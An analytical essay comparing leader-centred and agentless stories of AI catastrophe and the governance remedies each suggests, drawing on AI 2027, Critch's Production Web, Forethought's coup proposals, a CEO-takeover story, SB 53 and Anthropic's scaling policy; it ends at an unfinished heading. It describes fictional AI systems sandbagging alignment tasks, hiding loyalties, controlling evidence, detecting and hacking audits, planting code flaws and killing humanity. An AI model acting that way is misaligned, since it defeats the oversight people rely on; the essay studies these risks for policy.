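# Remedies Implied by Leader-Centred and Agentless Stories of AI Failure

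## The two kinds of story and the remedies they suggest

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often explain a danger by telling a story, a sequence of events that begins in something like the present and ends in catastrophe. Many of these stories fall into one of two groups. In leader-centred stories the outcome depends on what a few identifiable people decide, usually the heads of AI companies and the officials who oversee them. In agentless stories many actors follow their incentives and humans lose control anyway, though no single person or AI system causes the outcome. (An agent, in this literature, is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, so a company or a program can be one.)

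A reader who accepts a story will look for the point where somebody could have stopped the failure, and that point differs between the two kinds of story. If a few people decide the outcome, it makes sense to inform them, persuade them, bind them with rules or expose them. Such decision-maker measures include rules for AI companies, arguments aimed at insiders and legal protection for whistleblowers. If incentives drive the outcome, replacing the people in charge would change little, so a remedy has to change the incentives, the rules or the balance of power under which everyone acts. These structural measures include agreements between competitors, regulation of automated markets and efforts to maintain human bargaining power, which is the influence people have because firms and states need their work, taxes, spending, votes or obedience.

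An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. A developer's lead is the amount of time it is ahead of the next developer. Leads matter because of substitution, in which one actor refuses to do something and a competitor does it instead. Substitution is easiest when a developer has released open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer's later objections can't stop others from using them.

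One feared outcome is power concentration, in which a small group of people makes the decisions that matter for everyone. This could happen through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. A second feared outcome is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This can happen without anyone seizing power.

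### AI 2027

The best-known leader-centred story is *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. The scenario gives a month-by-month account of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads every other developer, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival.

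By September 2027 OpenBrain has built Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies run at roughly fifty times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could not distinguish honest statements from ones that only looked honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

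Agent-3, an older model assigned to monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as though the undisturbed copies had been working to do those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and AI takeover. This evidence is not proof, but OpenBrain's safety researchers send the leadership an internal memo asking them to shelve Agent-4 until they know more. The leadership is interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

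In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that progress is too fast, that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them, and that continuing to trust it risks an AI takeover. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of some extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain carry on at almost full speed.

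The story in *AI 2027* splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the committee's confidence by controlling what evidence reaches it. China's leader, now frightened, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, but the US President refuses because America is winning. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a deal to build a joint successor, and both governments mistake the deal for a peace settlement. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

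In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Ten people vote in each ending, so the difference between human extinction and survival is two members changing sides. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions older copies in isolation until their accounts contradict one another. That is enough to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that humans can read, but it could multiply the pace of AI research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

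OpenBrain's lead is now disappearing. To protect it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to effectively close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing US companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%. The heads of the absorbed companies cooperate because they get seats in the new structure. Eventually, a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls the most powerful technology in history, and a few of its members daydream about taking over the world. Humans survive, but Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee ever gives its power back.

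They also decline to recommend this course. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they do not endorse many of the choices people make in either branch.

Most of the measures aimed at decision-makers appear in this plot, which has a memo written to persuade, an employee who leaks it, and a committee meant to constrain the company. The leak happens in both endings. It gets the researchers a hearing with people who have the authority to act, but those people then vote, and the vote can go either way. A remedy meant only to get the warning out would therefore have achieved its aim even in the branch where everyone dies.

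### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, built his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* around stories with no such vote. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors coexist. Critch tells the main story, which he calls the Production Web, several times with different details.

In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into management software. The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that automate management close deals faster, and the others fall behind. Largely automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. One of them develops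 an engineering version of the software, which can improve the management version. Within a few years machines do nearly all the work in these firms, and the former staff have retired on generous terms.

For a while this looks like good fortune, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the firms have moved to purely digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, so regulators lose the paper trail. The boards of the automated companies can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. An antitrust lawsuit would be hopeless because the law judges harm by the effect on consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking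 water and eventually the oxygen in the air, none of which machines need.

Version 1b reverses the order of automation. Coding software comes first, and engineers automate their own jobs. Some companies then use it to produce automated negotiators, and management is automated later. The last paragraph is the same as in 1a.

In version 1c, human institutions resist more. Some banks keep pace by automating themselves. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the firms spend, why, and how society benefits. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules too or become less important. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but a government could do so only by waging civil war on the companies and everyone who lives off them. The web is not shut down, and the story again ends the same way.

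Critch's argument rests on telling the same story in three versions. They differ in whether managers or engineers are automated first, and in whether banks fall behind or automate. In all three, automation rises and human control falls, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure to produce.

### Replacing the actor

This suggests that we can tell the two kinds of story apart by asking whether replacing the person or firm that performs a crucial step would change the outcome. Replacing two committee members in *AI 2027* would save the human race, but if the first company to buy management software in the Production Web were replaced, another company would buy it the following quarter.

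Critch calls what survives the swap a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter which actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the path and the people at the back follow, and who is at the front changes several times along the way.

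Keeping just one member of that group out of the restaurant may be harder than persuading everyone that the place is overpriced. That one person would have to leave their friends, resist being fetched back and eat alone. A group's plan often rests on a fragile consensus, and a new suggestion can change everyone's mind at once, whereas a lone defector has to hold out against a consensus that is still in force. Critch thinks something similar may hold for AI, so that aligning or shutting down one system or one company might be insufficient and might even be harder than changing the arrangement they all operate in. His claim is tentative, and the restaurant example illustrates it without giving evidence for it. The two cases also differ in that the friends can talk to each other, while rival companies in different countries mostly can't or won't.

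According to Critch, a control loop keeps such a process on course. A thermostat is the simplest example. It measures the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature, and the heating closes that gap, whatever caused it. In the Production Web, the loop is market competition. A firm that automates becomes faster and cheaper and takes business from slower firms, which must then automate or shrink. If one firm's board has qualms about automating, other firms can still automate and take its business. An observer who has identified the loop can therefore predict that machines will gradually replace humans, without knowing which profession will go first. The observer can also see that blocking a single step will achieve little if the process can continue by another route.

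Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argues that the useful questions about a failure of this kind concern the market as a whole, such as whether monopolies exist, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators and whether there are unions. In his view, one firm's conduct is not enough to explain the failure.

The test is rougher than it looks, though, because structural pressures also shape much of *AI 2027*. Every argument for continuing with Agent-4 relies on DeepCent being only two months behind, and a different chief executive facing the same rival at the same distance might well have proposed the same compromise. The committee's vote matters as much as it does because OpenBrain has a lead it can give up. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) is a later variation in which two strong American competitors trail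 OpenBrain by a single month. A committee overseeing one company then decides much less, because two others can take that company's place within weeks. A decision that belongs to a leader-centred story when the lead is long can therefore belong to an agentless one when the lead is short.

The Production Web has the opposite weakness. Replacing one board would not change the ending, but replacing every board at once with people who would rather go bankrupt than cut humans out would. The test should therefore include how many actors would have to be different. That number is two in *AI 2027*, while in the Production Web it is most of the world's large companies and a fair number of governments.

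Critch describes the same catastrophe in two ways, each of which suggests a different intervention. In the agent-focused description, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part. The intervention is to try to ensure that all the agents have strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction. In the agent-agnostic description, competitive pressure produced processes that excluded humans first from control and then from existence. The intervention is to try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch considers the two interventions complementary and "arguably necessary", and compares the two views to chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body.

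The two kinds of story may well be compatible as descriptions, but the measures they recommend can still conflict. The forced merger in *AI 2027* removes competition between American companies, which someone worried about racing should welcome, but it does so by giving one small committee control of everything. Critch also concedes that the structural half of his advice is unfinished. Nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, or what its firms would have to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one.

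### Accident, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had drawn a related distinction two years earlier, in the 2019 article *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observed that discussion of AI risk tended to sort harms into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses a system for harmful ends. Both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the faulty system or the malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk for cases where AI changes the environment in which people act and makes harm more likely, even if the systems work and nobody intends harm.

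One of Critch's shorter stories shows how the categories overlap. Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons. In one version, each system automatically retaliates with everything it has. In the other, human officers watch the system's output under public orders to do the same. One country's system malfunctions, and in both versions everybody dies. Critch grants that this is an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the policy of deterring great threats with great threats is just as necessary to the result, and he suggests that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count the case as structural, because the countries deeply distrust each other and have no means of de-escalation. Putting a human in the loop, a popular safeguard, makes no difference here because the officers are under orders to do what the automated system would do.

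*AI 2027* also fits more than one heading. Agent-4's misalignment is an accident in this sense, since OpenBrain never intended it. The committee members' daydreams suggest misuse, and the two-month gap is structural. The story is leader-centred because Kokotajlo and colleagues make its ending depend on a vote.

### Whom readers blame

The classic evidence on whether a story's form affects how people assign responsibility comes from television news. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar ran a series of experiments in the 1980s, collected in his book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). Volunteers watched a tape of ordinary news items that included one report on a political issue, chosen by Iyengar. Some viewers saw an episodic report, which followed a particular case, such as one family without money for heating. Others saw a thematic report, which covered general conditions, such as national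 poverty figures or cuts to social programmes. Afterwards the viewers explained in their own words what caused the problem and what would solve it.

Viewers were more inclined to hold poor people themselves responsible after episodic reports on poverty, and more often named society or the government after thematic ones. The type of report made little difference for unemployment, because viewers blamed economic conditions and policy either way. Plausibly, the form of a story has most influence when the audience has no settled explanation of its own, as is probably the case for most people with AI catastrophe.

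In a more recent experiment, this one on AI, Ziv Epstein and colleagues varied the language used to describe a system that had produced a picture (*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, 2020). Some participants read about a tool, and others read about something more like an artist acting on its own. The wording changed how human-like participants thought the system was, and with that how they divided credit and responsibility between the machine and the people involved.

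Neither set of experiments used stories about the end of the world or tested whether people go on to support different laws, so they don't show that *AI 2027* creates demand for whistleblower protection or that the Production Web creates demand for treaties. They do give some reason to worry that someone who has absorbed only one kind of story may assume the causes it shows are the only ones. Iyengar's poverty results also suggest that people will tend to blame individuals and overlook wider conditions, because gripping stories nearly always follow particular characters.

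### Is the agentless story really agentless?

An early reviewer of Critch's essay called it among the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios. The reviewer objected, however, that its stories need a large part of the economy to make the most efficient change available every time, whether that means replacing managers or banks. In real markets, large companies can stay inefficient for years without failing, and customers sometimes revolt. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these points.

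That is probably right about the direction of the drift, since friction can slow a loop without stopping it, but it seems to underrate how much the speed matters. Version 1c depends on lax countries pulling ahead quickly enough to force the strict ones to follow. If that takes thirty years instead of three, the strict countries have time to notice, confer and act together. Critch makes the same point about war, where a slow conflict gives peacemakers more chances to intervene than a fast one.

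Kokotajlo has a more basic complaint. Replying to that review, he accepted that Critch had shown that some important problems do not concern agency, but he held that the biggest problems do and that the essay distracts from them. He cited similar comments by the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano.

Christiano's version is the most detailed. He argued that if the software running each company were aligned with the company's owners, the profits should reach the owners, and an automated chief executive that saw the oxygen running out should tell the board. If it kept quiet, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the supposedly agentless story would be about bad agents after all. Critch answered that the boards cause the problem themselves. Regular check-ins keep the software close to what a board wants but slow the company down, so each board cuts them back to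 stay competitive while wishing the other boards would stop doing so. Christiano was not persuaded, because he saw a system that behaves well only under daily supervision as exactly what alignment research is trying to prevent.

This depends on how much ground an actor loses by caring about people. Christiano thought very little. In an economy where the average participant reinvests 99% of income, one participant might reinvest only 95% and spend the rest on human welfare. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, the generous participant's wealth has grown by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900-fold. Its share of the total has dropped by roughly a third, though Christiano's own rough figure was a half. The loss is gradual, and taxes or treaties could easily offset it. Critch replied that the early advantages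 of ignoring human values are larger than this and spread by imitation. Once a ruthless business culture makes one country richer, its rivals copy the culture to keep up.

Neither of them settled the question, and the arithmetic can't, because it assumes the 95%. If looking after people lowers reinvestment by a few points, the agentless story moves too slowly to be frightening, and alignment deserves most of the effort. If it makes a system several times slower than a competitor at every decision, Critch's loop is a serious concern even among systems that do more or less what their owners ask. In 2021, Critch put at least a 10% chance on a race to the bottom between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century, against about 3% for a single power taking over the world.

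Kokotajlo's later work makes the disagreement look smaller. His team wrote a story in which two votes decide everything, but it now recommends a structural measure. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the team's recommended course, the United States and China strike a verified deal to hold off superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants all the major powers to join such an agreement.

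## Rules that limit what leaders of AI projects can do

If a few people decide how an AI story ends, the most direct remedy is to take away some of their options. The committee in *AI 2027* can vote for a course that leads to catastrophe because nobody outside it can overrule the vote. Better rules for how AI companies make decisions (lab governance) could require other people's consent for the most dangerous choices and a record of who made them.

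The most detailed plan of this kind is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They observe that seizing power has always taken many people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Coups are rare in established democracies largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that could do all these people's jobs would remove the need for their consent. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They would benefit from AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

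### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Such a workforce can come about without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a country under military threat buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state is commander-in-chief and insists that the robots follow his orders. The manufacturer, in a hurry, trains them to obey both him and the law without settling which takes priority. If he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

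The first countermeasure is a rule about what AI may do. Developers would write it into the model spec, a document that describes how a company wants its AI to behave and guides the AI's training. Forethought proposes that the AI follow the law, refuse to help with a coup and, when used in government, refuse to serve one party's interests. Developers would put similar terms into their contracts with governments, so that a president who wanted a more obedient version would have to renegotiate with the developer. Several independent groups would then try to get the AI to help with a coup, and the developer would fix any weaknesses they found.

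Governments would have to set the rules for autonomous weapons, because a company can't design an army's chain of command. No one person should control enough of these weapons to take over the country. That limit has to be low, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. One option is to put many lower-ranking officers in charge of a small group of machines each, so that a general can command the machines only through those officers. Another is to require several officials to approve any order to a large group of machines, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

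The rule that the AI must obey the law is the easier one to defeat, because some steps towards a coup are legal, or at least arguable. In a constitutional crisis, the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what the law is, and a president with good AI advisers will have a polished argument. In an emergency, leaders also have a reason to skip the testing. A very cautious rule makes the AI less useful, which gives leaders an excuse to remove the rule. Splitting command among officers seems sturdier because it doesn't depend on how a machine interprets the constitution, but it works only as long as the officers are human.

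### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but actually works for someone else. The most dangerous place to introduce one is inside an AI company, because companies use their current models to build the next ones. A compromised model can pass its loyalty on to its successors, and an army may eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. When Forethought published its proposals in April 2025, such deception was crude and easy to discover. At that time, anyone who wanted to corrupt a leading company's models would also have needed other people to do a lot of technical work, but an executive with an automated research staff would not need their help.

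Forethought wants companies to limit what that executive can do. Models that do AI research would refuse to insert hidden loyalties or get around security. The company would log what people ask these models to do, and reviewers would search the logs for patterns, since a request can look innocent on its own but suspicious alongside others. Different teams would handle different stages of development, more than one person would check the code, and no executive would have private access to a model without safeguards.

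Outside auditors would then look for hidden objectives by examining both the finished model and how the company trained it. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, an internal team could do the deeper audit and outsiders a shallower one. As a final precaution, armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted supplier could not control enough force for a coup.

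Each of these obstacles can fail. Logs are useless if the person they would incriminate can switch them off. Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and a sufficiently capable model may detect an audit and behave well until it ends. Buying weapons from several suppliers offers no protection if they all use the same company's model to design them, so a defence ministry would have to find out whose AI each supplier uses.

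### Exclusive access

Even if no AI system has an improper loyalty, a person with sole access to the best systems has an enormous advantage in hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Forethought expects access to narrow because rising costs will push smaller developers out and a company that automates its research will no longer have to give human researchers access to its strongest models. A chief executive can demand unmonitored use by citing productivity, and a president can do so by citing national security.

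The countermeasure is to share AI capabilities, and how widely depends on the capability. AI that gives strategic advice should normally go to the public or, failing that, to employees, auditors and all political parties. AI that finds security flaws should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Employees and auditors should have the AI research capabilities because they need them to detect tampering. Military capabilities shouldn't spread, but several government bodies should oversee them. Companies should also disclose what their best internal models can do, who is using them and with how much computing power, because people can't object to an advantage they don't know about. Forethought adds whistleblower protection in case disclosure fails.

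Sharing dangerous AI gives more people the chance to misuse it. Forethought replies that it is worst for exactly one actor to have it, and that sharing it among a few trusted parties who watch one another would remove much of the coup risk without giving the capability to terrorists. This is persuasive, but it depends on outsiders knowing what there is to share. A leader could keep the strongest model secret, or have a secretly loyal model deliberately do badly on tests. Merging all development into a single project would make this harder to catch, because no competitor would have comparable models to check the project's work against.

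### Removing the safeguards first

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this but still recommends them. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. People who benefit from a safeguard will defend it, and more easily if it imposes little burden. Many potential usurpers may also be opportunists, who would take power if an easy chance arose but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. This last argument is probably the strongest, although nobody has evidence on how common such opportunists are among AI executives and heads of state.

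Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also appeal to self-interest. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so every leader has a reason to want protection from the others. This argument weakens with time, because a leader who is clearly ahead no longer needs the protection. This is a reason to adopt the rules early.

### A coup, step by step

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story Alex Kastner wrote for the AI Futures Project in October 2025, most of these safeguards are missing or easy to get around. The story reuses OpenBrain, the fictional company from *AI 2027*, but this time alignment works, although checking an AI system's goals is still difficult. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension, since a company that can't check an AI system's goals can hardly be sure it has set the right ones. Members of the project estimate a 2% to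 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided AI itself does not take over.

In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will soon nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. He wonders whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill and doesn't dare ask his engineers, so he asks a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of the conversation.

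If a rule had extended the model spec to internal models, Agent-3 would have refused. If another had required the company to log every conversation, there would have been a record of its chief executive planning something close to treason, though this helps only if somebody outside his control reads it. A ban on models without safeguards would be simpler, but companies need such models to find out how dangerous their systems could be in the wrong hands.

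In August the copy of Agent-3 needs access to certain databases and computers, and needs some of the company's monitors switched off. The chief executive already has many permissions and has been collecting more. He gets the rest from a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams by telling them he is running a secret investigation into insider threats.

Kastner notes that a more mature company would have given him only the permissions his job needed, and would have required several people to approve sensitive access. But several people did approve in the story, so at least one approver would have to be someone the chief executive can't intimidate or fire, such as a government inspector. An alarm that went off outside the company whenever monitoring stopped would have helped for the same reason.

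With the monitors off, copies of Agent-3 retrain OpenBrain's models on corrupted data, and Agent-4 is already loyal to the chief executive when it comes into use. An independent audit of the new model and its training data before anyone relied on it would have been the last good chance to stop him.

Later that year the President creates an Oversight Committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access. This would have prevented the coup in July, but it makes no difference now because Agent-4 is already loyal to the chief executive and passes that loyalty on to Agent-5.

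In early 2028 the President merges the rival American projects, which are three to six months behind, into OpenBrain, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The rival executives are suspicious and win the right to audit Agent-5 with their own AI. Agent-5 can detect when it is being tested, make itself unreadable to weaker systems and hack the auditors' equipment, so the audit finds nothing. The Pentagon then asks Agent-5 to develop AI for autonomous weapons and misses the flaws that Agent-5 plants in the code. Buying from several suppliers would have limited the damage, but only one is left. The chief executive ends up ruling from behind a powerless president.

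One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* found the political part hard to believe. The commenter argued that TikTok could probably never have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power by quietly adjusting what people saw, and that the losers in such a large shift of power would notice. The commenter may be right, which would make 2028 much more dangerous for the chief executive. But the objection does not affect the events of August 2027, and by the time the losers noticed, he would have a superintelligence working for him.

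Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent all this more easily than it could prevent misalignment. That is plausible, because the decisive steps involve permissions, records and a few frightened employees, problems that banks and intelligence agencies already deal with. But the safeguards have to be in place before the company automates its research, and they have to apply to the company's leader.

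### What binds companies in late 2026

Few of these safeguards are law. The closest US law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*, the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from internal and external parties. DLA Piper (2025) adds that it must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that companies must also send their assessments of that risk to a state agency.

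All of this bears on the Kastner scenario, but each company writes its own framework. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the state's Attorney General enforces the law. BillTrack50 gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, which is very little for companies of this size.

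The law's definition of catastrophe also fits a coup poorly. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Kastner's chief executive takes over the country without hurting anyone, so a company's lawyers could argue that its framework needn't cover a takeover like his.

Outside audits remain voluntary in California. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a law that lets the state accredit auditors and another that will make auditors register from 2029, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Moses also notes that no California rule sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

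This could change. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects as California's. In Congress, however, the proposed FRONTIER Act would bar new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

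The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable models. Developers can show that they are meeting those duties by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice, or they can comply with the Act in another way. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California, where companies publish their transparency reports, with the EU, where the AI Act has them disclose similar information directly to regulators. Regulators can see information that a company would never publish, but the public then depends on them to act on it.

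Model specs are voluntary. OpenAI publishes one, Anthropic publishes a similar document called a constitution, and each company decides what its document contains and which models it covers. A company's safety policy can also promise more than the law requires. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so it was free to withdraw its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

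### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases the safeguards the company needs on the capabilities of its models. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023. In the first, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

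Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, was more specific. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, and no temporary measure was good enough, the company would delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was ready.

Anthropic's promise to pause was never unconditional, because a footnote contained an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act.

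Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this system. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

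Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. And if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

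Anthropic used to be committed to pausing unless it invoked the exception. Now it can continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors, which is hard to get in a close race. With DeepCent two months behind, OpenBrain would presumably have had to stop or openly invoke the exception under the old policy, but it would probably have no duty to stop under the new one.

Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. The first is that its test results turned out to be ambiguous. Its models have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high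 either, and ambiguous results are a weak basis for persuading anyone else to act. The second is that US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third is that some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for a single company, since the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. He puts design flaws in the old policy first. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the expected security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He thinks outsiders would mostly have seen a pause by Anthropic alone as a false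 alarm. Anthropic's policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

By this account, the promise was likely to become very hard to keep within about two years, and Anthropic rewrote it before then. Anthropic may still have been right to do so, because a rule that takes the more careful company out of the race could increase the danger. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little protection against the decisions of that company's leaders.

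The old policy had some effect while it lasted. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required many busy teams to cooperate. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Karnofsky and Anthropic both have a stake in this account, but the mechanism they describe is believable: companies don't like to miss a standard they have publicly set for themselves, even when nobody can force them to meet it.

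Competition should weaken rules against coups less than it weakens promises to pause. A company that pauses can fall behind its competitors, whereas logging the chief executive's use of AI takes some time and may cause some embarrassment. Anthropic's policy has become stricter on this point. Version 2.2 excluded insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights from the scope of its security standard. In Version 3.4, Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, companies will probably need controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

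That sentence, however, is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It does plan to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate, and the board and an outside trust are told afterwards. Even a perfect rule at Anthropic would not restrain the head of another company, so a plotter needs only one developer without such a rule. Only a law could impose one on every developer, and SB 53 lets each company decide how tightly to control its own chief executive.

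## Persuading insiders and protecting whistleblowers

A safeguard at an AI company does little if nobody objects when the company's leader bypasses it. In Kastner's story, several employees approve the chief executive's request for more access, and any of them could have refused, argued with him or told somebody outside. Persuasion is meant to change what insiders and their leaders want to do, while whistleblower protection is meant for insiders who have failed to persuade anyone and take the evidence to somebody with more power.

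### How a warning becomes a decision

Persuasion can avert a disaster only if an insider learns of the danger and convinces colleagues or a leader. The leader must then have the authority to act and enough freedom to use it.

The insider may never learn of the danger. Companies restrict who can see their most sensitive projects, and what an employee sees may be as ambiguous as the evidence against Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The problem gets worse as a company automates its research, because fewer people see the work.

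Colleagues are also hard to convince. Much of their wealth may be in the company's shares, which would be worth less after a long delay. Most people at a leading AI company have already heard that the technology could be catastrophic and decided it's better to build it themselves than to leave it to somebody else. Another argument probably won't persuade them, although new evidence might.

A convinced leader may still lack the authority to act, because a board, an investor or a government can overrule or replace them. Even a leader with full authority may not be able to change the outcome by refusing, because someone else can do what they refuse to do.

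### The OpenAI board in November 2023

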